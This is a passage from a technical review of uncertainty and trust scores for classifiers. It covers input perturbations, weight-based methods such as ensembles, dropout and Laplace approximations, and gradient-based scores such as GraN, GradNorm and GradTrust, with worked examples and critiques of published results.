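Confidence deviation can also miss a change of class, because it compares the top probabilities even when they belong to different classes. If the network had given the second class a confidence of 0.665 on the JPEG copy, that row would have contributed nothing, and D would have fallen to 0.029. Kalita and Singh also try versions that detect the change by following the probability of the original class or comparing the whole lists of probabilities.

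A low deviation can also come from a network that has little confidence in any of its predictions. For the CIFAR-10 network whose last layer trained for only 50 steps, the published averages imply a deviation of about 0.02, compared with about 0.03 for the same network fully trained. The briefly trained network's confidence was already low, so it had little room to fall.

### The networks behind the numbers

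Kalita and Singh tested the framework on CIFAR-10, STL-10, OCTMNIST (retinal scans) and Intel-Scene (scene photographs in six classes). Each run scored 1,000 test images.

| Networks | Number | Datasets | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks | 4 | all four | 48 |
| Pretrained vision transformers | 3 | all four | 36 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 14 | CIFAR-10 | 42 |
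| Mixed collection | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 39 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 4 | all but STL-10 | 36 |

Vision transformers are a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches. The pretrained networks keep the weights they learned on ImageNet, and only a new last layer learns the classes of the target dataset. Every combination of network and dataset ran with three random seeds, which makes 201 evaluations. (Further networks, retrained on the retinal scans and the scenes in various ways, served as controls.)

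The 201 evaluations are not fully independent. The mixed collection includes the seven pretrained networks from the first two rows, and for the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a new seed changes the test images and the noise but not the training. Still, the evaluations cover far more kinds of network than most studies of perturbation scores do, and include a comparison with MSP for each one.

### The changes that flip labels

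Kalita and Singh measured the strength of each change as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images at the network's input, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The flip rates are averages over the four pretrained convolutional networks.

| Change | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: labels flipped | OCTMNIST: distance | OCTMNIST: labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
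| Brightness | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

JPEG compression changed almost eight times as many predicted labels on CIFAR-10 as brightening did, even though brightening moved the images twice as far from the originals. This is probably because brightening shifts all the pixels together and leaves edges and textures in place. JPEG works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image is only four blocks wide.

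Matching the changes by pixel distance would therefore not make them equally severe, and an average over the six can hide which one caused most of the flips. On CIFAR-10, JPEG accounts for 42% of flips, while on OCTMNIST, noise and blur together account for 79%. The same label stability, such as 0.9, thus reflects different weaknesses on the two datasets.

The choice of input changes also affects which networks look most consistent. Kalita and Singh ranked their networks by average consistency score across all six changes, then compared this ranking with rankings based on fewer changes. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation with the full ranking was 0.44 for rankings based on a single change and 0.88 for rankings based on five.

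On a laptop graphics card, using seven forward passes instead of one took 7.9 times as long for VGG-16, a large network, and 15.2 times as long for MobileNetV2, a small one. The passes alone should take about seven times as long. Preparing the copies presumably takes about the same time for every network, so it adds proportionally more to the running time of a fast one.

### How far the logits must move

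A label flips when the change in the logits closes the margin. Kalita and Singh prove a lower bound on the size of that change.

Let a be the class predicted for the original and b the class that replaces it, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits. After the flip, b's logit is at least as large as a's (a tie counts as a flip):

z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a

Moving the terms around gives Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_b. Since b was at best the runner-up, the right side is at least the margin m, and so

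m ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a ≤ |Δ_a| + |Δ_b|

For any two numbers u and v, (u + v)² is at most 2(u² + v²), because the second minus the first equals (u − v)², which is never negative. Applied to |Δ_a| and |Δ_b|, this gives

|Δ_a| + |Δ_b| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_a² + Δ_b²)

The two squares under the root are among the terms of ‖Δ‖², the sum of the squared changes in all the logits, so their sum can't exceed it. Therefore

m ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

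With the logits (2, 1, 0), the margin is 1, and no logit change shorter than 1/√2 = 0.707 can flip the label. The change (−0.5, 0.5, 0) has this length and produces a tie, so the constant √2 cannot be improved. Most changes that reach the boundary are longer. At input A of the hand-worked network, the shortest step to the boundary moves the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1.2, 1.2, 0.2), a change of length 0.849.

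A large change in the logits need not change the predicted class. For example, adding 10 to each of the three logits gives a change of length 17.3 but leaves every probability the same.

The proof requires no assumptions about the network. Combined with a local Lipschitz constant L for the logits, the inequality gives the certified distance m / (√2 L) from earlier. Kalita and Singh instead use the inequality to certify from the margin alone that a prediction is unlikely to flip.

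It also limits what label stability can contribute. The margin can be computed from the original input alone, so the copies add information only through Δ. They help to find errors if the logits of wrong predictions tend to move further than those of correct predictions with the same clean logits. Kalita and Singh find almost no such tendency for mild changes to clean images.

### Letting the network pick the change

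A fixed list of changes may miss the one that a particular prediction is sensitive to. Attribution methods estimate how much each input number contributed to the network's top output, and in 2019 Jha and colleagues used them to decide which numbers to alter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the resulting attribution-based confidence metric, which draws a random sample of nearby inputs, weighted by the attributions, and checks whether the prediction is stable across the sample. *TEFL* (2022), which applies the metric to managing mobile networks, explains that the sample is weighted because altering features with low attributions will probably not change the label.

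If the attributions are accurate, the result is a conservative estimate of the stability found by altering every number with equal probability. That accuracy is a substantial assumption, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for a separate argument to justify it. Attributions for the top logit alone can also miss a number that could change the prediction. In the hand-worked network, the top logit is 2x₁, so x₂ gets no attribution, yet raising x₂ from 1 to just above 2 makes the second class win.

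The basic score in *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) uses only the original image. It is the sum of the squared probabilities, ĝ = Σ pₖ², which is 0.511 for the running example. The method rejects the prediction when (1 − ĝ) / ĝ exceeds a threshold. An optional step uses the gradient to move every pixel by 0.00035 in the direction that raises this ratio, so that the prediction looks less certain, and then computes the score on this single altered copy.

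Why this might help is easiest to see in a variant of the score that uses the MSP instead of ĝ. With two classes, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) is the margin. Moving each input number by ε in the unfavourable direction therefore leaves a margin of approximately

m − ε‖∇m‖₁

where ‖∇m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Inputs A and B both have a margin of 1, but their slopes add up to 3 and 9. If we ignore the third class and take ε = 0.1, the step leaves A with a margin of 0.7 and B with only 0.1 (assuming B's slopes stay constant along the way). The altered score is thus a blend of confidence and sensitivity, and ε sets the weight of the sensitivity.

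On CIFAR-10, the step raised the AUROC for telling correct predictions from wrong ones from 0.940 to 0.952. At the threshold that rejected 95% of the errors, the share of correct predictions also rejected fell from 17.9% to 13.9%. On three other image datasets, the AUROC rose by 0.007 to 0.012. Without the step, the score performed almost the same as MSP on all four datasets. ODIN, an older method that changes the input slightly to raise the confidence instead, did best on average with no change to the input.

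Gains of this size may not be reliable. Granese and colleagues had no separate data for tuning, so they tried 24 step sizes and reported the setting that did well on average across the test datasets. Also, their variant based on the MSP, without the pixel step, ranks predictions in exactly the same order as the MSP, so the two AUROCs should be identical, but their table lists 0.685 and 0.938 on CIFAR-10. Rounding or the range of thresholds may explain the difference, but a calculation that can be off by 0.25 is weak evidence for a gain of 0.012.

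### Moving the input towards a typical example

Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, instead look for a small change to the input that makes the network as certain as possible of the class it already predicted. They assume that training examples form tight clusters in the network's last layer of features, and call the centre of each cluster its mode. A clear photograph of a cat should already be close to a mode. An odd one is further away, and the distance measures how little the training data support the prediction.

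The method searches for the change Δx that minimises

L(x + Δx, ŷ) + λ‖Δx‖₁

The first term is the loss for the predicted class ŷ, and the second penalises the total size of the pixel changes, with λ set to 0.001. The search divides the logits by a temperature of 5 before the softmax to counteract saturation. This lowers a two-class confidence of 0.999 to 0.80, where the slope is large enough for the search to use. The TRUST score is the cosine similarity between the features before and after the pixel changes. If the features changed from (3, 1) to (4, 0), the score would be 0.949. If they changed from (1, 2) to (4, 0), it would be 0.447.

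Harikumar and Rana argue that the cosine makes the score robust because, near a mode, an error in the estimated angle barely changes the cosine. At 5 degrees, the cosine changes by about an eleventh of the error in the angle. But it shrinks real differences in angle between two predictions by the same factor, so it isn't clear that the ranking improves.

They tested the score by sorting the test images by score and measuring accuracy among the highest-scoring ones. A lower AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) is better.

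| Score on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, top 20% | Accuracy, top 60% | Accuracy, all | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.15% | 97.95% | 89.00% | 0.024 |
| SIRC | 91.30% | 92.47% | 92.06% | 0.083 |
| TRUST | 100.00% | 99.65% | 92.06% | 0.011 |
| LogitNorm | 99.95% | 99.38% | 94.36% | 0.009 |
| LogitNorm with TRUST | 99.95% | 99.82% | 94.36% | 0.006 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off, SIRC adds a second signal to the MSP, and LogitNorm limits the size of the logits during training.

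The table has no row for plain MSP on the ordinarily trained network, which would be the most useful comparison. SIRC is a poor substitute because it did worse than a random ranking, which would have an AURC of about 0.079 on this network, equal to the network's overall error rate. MSP normally does far better. In Kalita and Singh's tests, it had an AURC of 0.029 on CIFAR-10, with networks that made more mistakes. Something may have gone wrong with the SIRC baseline. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same network. There, TRUST lowered the AURC from 0.009 to 0.006.

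On TinyImageNet (64-pixel photographs, here limited to classes the network handled reasonably well), every prediction in the top fifth was correct, compared with 88.57% for dropout. But when the user accepted 80% of the predictions, 94.29% were correct for dropout and 85.36% for TRUST. The dropout network was also more accurate overall, so neither comparison measures the quality of the ranking alone. On CIFAR-10, the lowest TRUST scores went to rare poses and images with wrong labels, which could make the method useful for cleaning a dataset.

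The search runs for up to 10,000 steps and may take several seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, which rules out real-time use. Harikumar and Rana add that the score works less well with small networks.

### Language models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an altered image is a reworded question. Some methods paraphrase the prompt, ask again and measure how much the answers differ, but this requires repeated queries. The probability of each word is a less helpful baseline than the MSP is for images, because a word can have a low probability when other wordings would be equally good. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrote "At" with a probability of 0.252, although its reasoning was probably not in doubt at that point. The paper perturbs the embeddings to locate the uncertain steps.

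In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) perturb the probabilities of a model's answers. They ask the model the same question several times and use a second model to group answers that mean the same thing. They calculate each answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fit a smooth curve to these answer probabilities, treat the curve as a state of a quantum system, and use the standard equations of perturbation theory to calculate how much the state would shift under a slight disturbance. A large shift indicates that the probability is unstable.

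The method applies a first-order calculation, like a gradient, to a fitted description of the answers, without rerunning the model on a changed prompt. It then adjusts each answer's probability to raise its entropy, allowing a bigger adjustment where the probability is unstable. Finally, it adds up the probabilities within each group and computes an entropy over the groups. A high value is a warning that the model may be making things up.

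The question in the worked example is which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Five of the ten answers were Saudi Arabia, and the other five were each a different country. Vipulanandan and colleagues write that the adjustment raised the probability of Saudi Arabia, but in their table the probability falls from 0.888 to 0.859. They also write that the adjustment lowered the entropy from 0.225 to 0.130, but those two values come from different entropy formulas. When the second formula is used for both, the entropy rises from 0.101 to 0.130, as expected, since the adjustment is designed to raise it.

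Vipulanandan and colleagues tested their method in 116 experiments with eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and one of mathematical word problems. They report that it consistently beat the alternatives, including one that learns from labelled answers. They summarise the results as win rates, which give how often one method beat another but not by how much. The models are small by current standards. The method also needs token probabilities, so it cannot run on a hosted model that returns only text.

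## Measuring uncertainty through the model's weights

All the scores so far examine how the output depends on the input while the network's weights stay fixed. One can also change the weights for a given input. The weights depend partly on chance, such as their random starting values and which photographs were in the training set. If training had gone a little differently, the network would still give the same answer for most inputs but a different one for some, and its predictions for those inputs deserve less trust.

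Training thousands of networks to check one prediction is impractical, so most methods approximate the result. Some train a few networks or randomly disable parts of one. Others use gradients to estimate how different weights would change the prediction.

### Ensembles and dropout

The most direct approximation is to train an ensemble of, say, five networks on the same data from different random starting weights, run them all on the new input and average their probabilities. If the networks disagree, the answer depends on which one happened to be trained. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as a single network, and storing them takes five times as much memory. Kalita and Singh's ensembles of five last layers need far less of both, but they leave out any disagreement that would arise in the earlier layers.

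Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally turned off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on and run the same input many times. Each run uses a different subset of the units, and the spread of the outputs approximates the spread among separately trained networks. The approximation is rough because all the runs share the same weights.

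### Noise and lack of knowledge

A network can be uncertain because its input is ambiguous, as when a photograph is so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations. *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Lee and AlRegib, 2020) describes it as irreducible even with more data. A network can also be uncertain because its training data was incomplete, as when a sharp photograph shows a breed that was missing from the training set. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it.

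Changing the weights mainly reveals model uncertainty. If several networks have all learned that such blurred photographs are equally likely to be cats and dogs, they will agree on a probability of 0.5. Mutual information separates this case from real disagreement. For M networks with probabilities p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ and average p̄, it is

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

where H is the predictive entropy. The average of the networks' own entropies estimates the noise, and whatever remains of the total is disagreement. Three invented pairs of networks show the difference.

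| Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

A developer can use mutual information to decide whether to collect more training data, which could help in the bottom row but not in the middle one. It is seriously flawed as a trust score because it gives the confident prediction in the top row and the coin toss in the middle row the same value, although the coin toss is wrong half the time. The entropy of the average is high for both kinds of uncertainty, which is usually what someone looking for errors wants.

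### Entropy against dropout variance

Shen (2026), in *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes*, compared entropy with dropout variance, the variance of the predicted probabilities across passes with dropout on. The models are graph neural networks, so they predict a protein's functions partly from the proteins it interacts with. The data cover 24 human tissues, and a protein can have any combination of 121 functions, each with its own predicted probability.

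Shen ran each network 20 times with dropout on and used the Spearman correlation to measure how well each score ranked the proteins by their loss, averaged over the 121 functions. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Layers in the network | Entropy and loss | Dropout variance and loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.868 | 0.449 |
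| 6 | 0.891 | 0.529 |

The average distance of the probabilities from 0.5 did slightly better still, with correlations of 0.853 to 0.911 once the sign is flipped, and it needs no entropy calculation.

Shen argues that dropout variance does poorly because it peaks when the probability is near 0.5, while the highest losses come from confident wrong predictions. But entropy also peaks at 0.5, so this can't be the whole explanation. Testing against loss probably also favours entropy, because a prediction's expected loss is exactly its entropy if the network's probabilities are accurate. The entropy in this comparison also comes from probabilities averaged over the dropout passes, so it already reflects some of the disagreement between the passes.

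The results might differ for a task with one correct class and a simple right-or-wrong outcome. But with the same 20 passes, the entropy of the average worked much better here than the variance.

### Estimating the variance from one network

Calculus can replace the extra networks if the plausible weights lie close to the trained ones. Let f(w) be an output for a fixed input, such as the logit margin, and let w* be the trained weights. For nearby weights,

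f(w) ≈ f(w*) + g·(w − w*)

where g is the parameter gradient of f at w*. Suppose training could have produced weights scattered around w* with covariance matrix Σ, a table that records how much each weight varies and how the weights vary together. The constant f(w*) contributes no variance, and the variance of the remaining term is the average of gᵀ(w − w*)(w − w*)ᵀg. Since g does not depend on w, this gives

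Var f ≈ gᵀΣg

The matrix Σ connects the score to the training data. Suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, so the gradient for an input with features (h₁, h₂) is (h₁, h₂). All 99 training examples have the features (1, 0), so they provide information only about the first weight. If both weights have a variance of 1 before training and the noise also has variance 1, the standard Bayesian calculation lowers the first weight's variance to 0.01 and leaves the second's at 1.

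A new input with features (1, 0) then has a predictive variance of 0.01, and one with features (0, 1) has a variance of 1. The gradient norm is 1 for both. A score based on the norm alone treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others, so it is the same for a familiar input and for one that depends entirely on a weight the data never constrained.

The choice of output also matters, because probabilities saturate. With two classes, the variance of the probability p is about p²(1 − p)² times the variance of the margin, so at high confidence it is tiny even when the margin is uncertain. Dropout variance has the same problem when it is computed from probabilities.

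In practice, Σ usually comes from the curvature of the training loss around w*. The more steeply the loss rises when some combination of weights changes, the more precisely the data determine that combination, because fewer values fit the data well. The Laplace approximation estimates Σ by inverting the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

*Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) uses the gradient and Hessian of the training loss to estimate how much a prediction would change if the model had been fitted to different training data. At the trained weights w*, the gradient is close to zero. If another sample of training examples would make it r instead, a single Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation of the loss, puts the new weights at about w* − H⁻¹r, where H is the Hessian. Repeating this for many samples gives an ensemble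 of predictions without retraining.

Schulam and Saria call the method resampling uncertainty estimation. They report that it detected inaccurate predictions more effectively than existing tools for auditing a trained model, and that its estimated distributions were competitive with those of Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. Unlike those two, it does not require the model to be trained in a particular way.

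### Fitting the covariance into memory

A network with 200 million weights has a covariance matrix with 4 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store. One simplification sets the variance to zero for the directions in weight space that affect the predictions on the training data, and to one for all other directions. Let the k columns of a matrix U be perpendicular directions of unit length that span the first group. The predictive variance becomes

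‖g‖² − ‖Uᵀg‖²

which is the part of the squared gradient that lies outside the directions the training data determine. In the example with two weights, U contains only the first axis, and the two inputs get scores of 0 and 1.

Storing U still takes a lot of memory, because with k = 100 and 200 million weights it contains 20 billion numbers. Sketched Lanczos approximates the same score without storing U. It uses the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the most important directions one after another by multiplying vectors by the curvature matrix, and can do this without writing that matrix down. Sketched Lanczos compresses each direction as soon as it is found, using a random matrix S that turns 200 million numbers into a much shorter list while nearly preserving lengths, and then discards the original. After compressing all k directions, it makes the compressed versions perpendicular to one another,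 which gives a small matrix U_S. For a new input, it compresses the gradient g in the same way and computes ‖g‖² − ‖U_Sᵀ(Sg)‖².

The length of the compressed lists must grow with k and with the accuracy required, but only logarithmically with the number of weights. If 10,000 numbers per direction are enough, U_S contains a million numbers instead of 20 billion.

The sketched score does not always detect unfamiliar images well. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 200,000 weights, it separated test photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.76, but from CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of only 0.54. For a small digit network, its AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing was 0.26, worse than chance, while an ensemble reached 0.94. These tests do not measure how well the score finds mistakes on familiar images.

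### The gradient of the loss, without a label

A simpler family of scores drops Σ and uses the parameter gradient of the loss, which training computes with a backward pass through the network (backpropagation). Training moves the weights against this gradient, so a large gradient means the network would have to change a lot to fit the label.

There is no true label at prediction time, so the method needs a substitute. It computes the loss against this substitute, backpropagates without updating the weights, and reduces each layer's gradient to one or a few numbers. It then either uses these numbers as the score or trains a small classifier to compute a score from them.

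Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, use the predicted class as the substitute. A large gradient then means the network would need considerable relearning even if its own answer were right, which they interpret as uncertainty. They tried seven summaries of the gradient: the sum of the absolute slopes, the Euclidean norm, the minimum, the maximum, the mean, the skewness and the kurtosis (the last two describe the shape of the slopes' distribution). The mean, skewness and kurtosis were unsuitable for use with a threshold.

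They used 280,000 handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection. They trained ten small convolutional networks, each on 60,000 digits, and tested each on 200,000 others. The table gives the average AUROC for separating correctly classified digits from misclassified digits, from handwritten letters and from greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Score | Wrongly classified digits | Letters | CIFAR-10 |
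|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9782 | 0.8762 | 0.9913 |
| Entropy | 0.9774 | 0.8844 | 0.9942 |
| Sum of absolute slopes | 0.9777 | 0.8722 | 0.9807 |
| Euclidean norm of the gradient | 0.9778 | 0.8727 | 0.9834 |

For finding wrong digits, the gradient norm is practically tied with MSP. On the unfamiliar images it does slightly worse than entropy.

To test whether gradients add anything to entropy, Oberdiek and colleagues fed the entropy and all the gradient summaries for every layer to several small classifiers. The best of these reached 0.9779 on wrong digits, no better than MSP alone. On letters, the best reached 0.8934, which is 0.009 higher than entropy alone. A small neural network trained on the same features did worse, reaching 0.946 on wrong digits.

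Adding 200 images each of noise, CIFAR-10 photographs and characters from other alphabets to that small network's training data raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.966 on a mixture of five kinds of unfamiliar image. This was just above MSP's 0.958, but three of the five kinds were the ones added in training. On wrong digits, the network still trailed MSP, with an AUROC of 0.967 against 0.978.

### How much of the gradient is confidence

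The near-tie on wrong digits has a simple algebraic explanation. Let y be the substitute label, written as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. The cross-entropy loss is L = −Σ yₖ ln pₖ, and since ln pₖ = zₖ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), its slope with respect to the logit zⱼ is

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

The last layer computes the logits from a list of features h, which the earlier layers produce. The logit of class j is zⱼ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where wⱼ is that class's list of weights and bⱼ is a constant. The slope of zⱼ with respect to wⱼ is h. By the chain rule, the gradient for all the last layer's weights together is

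∇L = (p − y)hᵀ

a table with one row per class. Nothing in it is new to the network, which has already computed both p and h to make its prediction. The gradient doesn't even require a backward pass.

The hand-worked network from earlier has one layer, so its features are its inputs, and h is (1, 1) at input A. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the first class is the prediction, so p − y is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). This vector has length 0.424, h has length 1.414, and the norm of the gradient is the product of the two lengths, 0.600.

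With absolute values, the link to confidence is exact. The entry of p − y for the predicted class has the absolute value 1 − MSP, and the other entries also add up to 1 − MSP. The sum of the absolute slopes in the last layer is therefore

2(1 − MSP) · ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute features. If that sum were the same for every input, this score would rank predictions exactly as MSP does.

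The earlier layers have the same problem, because backpropagation starts from p − y and passes it through the whole network. With two classes, the norm of the full gradient is (1 − p)‖∇m‖, where ∇m is the margin's gradient with respect to the weights. The input gradient of the loss also contains the factor 1 − p, so the parameter gradient saturates in the same way. Only the other factor, ‖h‖ or ‖∇m‖, can add information beyond the confidence, and in the EMNIST results it made no visible difference to finding errors.

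### Blurring the input first

*GraN* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) changes one step of the procedure by computing the loss on a slightly blurred copy of the image. The network's prediction for the original image serves as the substitute label, and the loss compares the output for the blurred copy with that label. After backpropagation, GraN adds up the absolute slopes in each layer, and a logistic regression turns the sums into a probability that the prediction is wrong.

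With the blur, the sum for the last layer becomes 2(1 − p̃)‖h̃‖₁, where p̃ is the probability the network assigns to the original class on the blurred copy, and h̃ is the copy's list of features. The blur should help because the sum tends to grow when blurring lowers p̃. GraN is thus partly a perturbation score with a single altered copy. Lust and Condurache found that the blur improved the results, though the method also works without it.

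They compared GraN with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how an input's activations at each layer lie relative to those of 100 stored training images. These AUROCs are for detecting mistakes on unaltered test images.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | LID | GraN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96.89% | 0.974 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.47% | 0.873 | 0.893 |
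| SVHN house numbers | 90.29% | 0.835 | 0.919 |

GraN also did better when random noise caused the mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.892 against 0.817 on CIFAR-10 and 0.878 against 0.808 on SVHN. For CIFAR-10, GraN's logistic regression has 35 adjustable numbers, while LID has to store 307,266 numbers, nearly all of them pixel values from images. In Lust and Condurache's implementation, GraN took 0.5% of LID's computing time.

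Unfortunately, there is no comparison with MSP, even though the last-layer sum contains a closely related quantity. MSP also needs no training, whereas GraN's logistic regression learns from hundreds of known mistakes. The MNIST result is imprecise too, because a network with 96.89% accuracy makes only 311 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, and just a fifth of those, about 62, were available for testing the detectors.

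### Labels that fit no image

Instead of the predicted class, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) uses a substitute label u that gives every class the same probability. Its score, GradNorm, is the norm of the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from u to the softmax output p, which measures how far p is from uniform. For the last layer, this gradient is (p − u)hᵀ.

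This reverses the meaning of the norm. When a network gives every class the same probability, its output already matches the uniform label and the gradient is zero, while a confident prediction produces a large gradient. At input A, p − u is (0.332, −0.089, −0.243). A large GradNorm therefore indicates a familiar input, and the paper reports superior performance at detecting unfamiliar ones on a large ImageNet benchmark. Confidence is again one of the two factors, but a high value now suggests that the prediction is more trustworthy.

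Lee and AlRegib go further and use a label that assigns the image to every class at once. They reason that if the image is familiar, the network already has suitable features and only has to connect them to the new label. If the image is unfamiliar, the network would also have to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger. They record the squared length of the gradient for each set of parameters in each layer and feed these values to a small neural network.

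Their loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With the usual probability σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for each logit z, the last-layer gradient is proportional to (σ − 1)hᵀ. Unlike the softmax, σ depends on the overall level of the logits, so this score can use information that MSP discards. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) have identical softmax probabilities, but the first set gives σ values of 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5, while the second gives three values within 0.0001 of 1 and hence hardly any gradient.

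Lee and AlRegib trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on one dataset and measured how well several methods distinguished that dataset's test images from those of another.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Mahalanobis | All-classes gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.883 | 0.971 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.901 | 0.997 | 0.932 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.815 | 0.951 | 0.998 |
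| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 0.837 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

However, the small neural network behind the last column was trained on gradients from the same datasets it was tested on. It used 40% of the familiar and unfamiliar gradients for training and another 40% for validation. MSP doesn't train on unfamiliar images, and a detector in use couldn't train on the ones it will meet, because nobody knows in advance what they will look like.

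The method also detected corrupted photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on CIFAR-10 images with the mildest level of noise. This ability is of limited use for a trust score, because a network may well classify a slightly noisy photograph correctly. A detector that flags nearly all such photographs is measuring whether the image has changed, and a user relying on it would reject many good predictions.

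Igoe and colleagues ask the obvious question in the title of their 2022 paper, *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (OOD is short for "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data). One could answer it for a particular score by comparing the gradient with the quantities used to compute it. If the same small classifier, trained on the same examples, does just as well with p and h as with the gradient, then the gradient was only a roundabout way of combining them. Comparing the gradient with MSP alone cannot show this.

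### GradTrust and the simple measures

In *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) focus on ordinary mistakes rather than unfamiliar images. Their score, GradTrust, is based on how much the network's last layer would have to change to predict something else. They argue that a prediction is more trustworthy when switching to the most likely alternatives would take a larger change.

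The substitute label t is 1 for the ten most probable classes other than the predicted class and 0 for the rest, including the predicted class. The loss is the squared difference between the logits and t. GradTrust computes the gradient for each class's weights in the last layer and takes the variance of its entries. It then divides the largest variance by the average variance of the other likely classes.

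GradTrust's published formula depends only on the logits, so one could compute the score without any gradients. With a squared loss, the gradient for class i is proportional to (zᵢ − tᵢ)h, so the variance of its entries is proportional to (zᵢ − tᵢ)² times the variance of the entries of h. The features h are the same for every class, so their variance cancels in the ratio, leaving the largest value of (zᵢ − tᵢ)² divided by an average of the others.

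For the logits (2, 1, 0), with both other classes as alternatives, t is (0, 1, 1) and the squared differences are 4, 0 and 1. The score is 4 divided by the mean of the other two, 0.5, which gives 8. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the margin and all the probabilities unchanged, but the score falls to 144 divided by 90.5, or about 1.6. GradTrust resembles a margin expressed as a ratio, so it also depends on the general level of the logits.

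Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested it on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet with 14 pretrained networks. They sorted the predictions by score, plotted accuracy against the score's percentile and measured the area under the curve. A larger area is better. The table shows four of the networks, including the oldest and least accurate one and two vision transformers. Purview is a later gradient method from Lee and AlRegib's group.

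| Network | MSP | Margin | ODIN | Dropout | GradNorm | Purview | GradTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.542 | 0.589 | 0.501 | 0.921 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.816 | 0.857 | 0.841 | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.717 | 0.922 |
| ViT-b-16 | 0.860 | 0.887 | 0.627 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.878 |
| Swin-b | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.681 | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.807 | 0.884 |

GradTrust beat MSP on all 14 networks. The plain margin beat GradTrust on five of them, all among the seven most accurate. In a further test on five video networks, the margin had the higher area on two. GradTrust helps most on older networks, which fewer people now use.

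The margin beat all four specialised detectors (ODIN, Monte Carlo dropout, GradNorm and Purview) on 12 of the 14 networks. Prabhushankar and AlRegib point out that ODIN and GradNorm were designed to recognise unfamiliar images, and that a familiar image can still be difficult to classify. They also found that negative log-likelihood did well on the older networks. This measure normally requires the true label, and the paper doesn't define a version without it. It can't be the negative logarithm of the MSP, because that would rank the predictions exactly as MSP does.

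Some of the mistakes GradTrust flagged were arguably not mistakes. In several photographs with high MSP and low GradTrust, the official label was wrong, or both the label and the prediction described something in the picture. In others, the label and the prediction were near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

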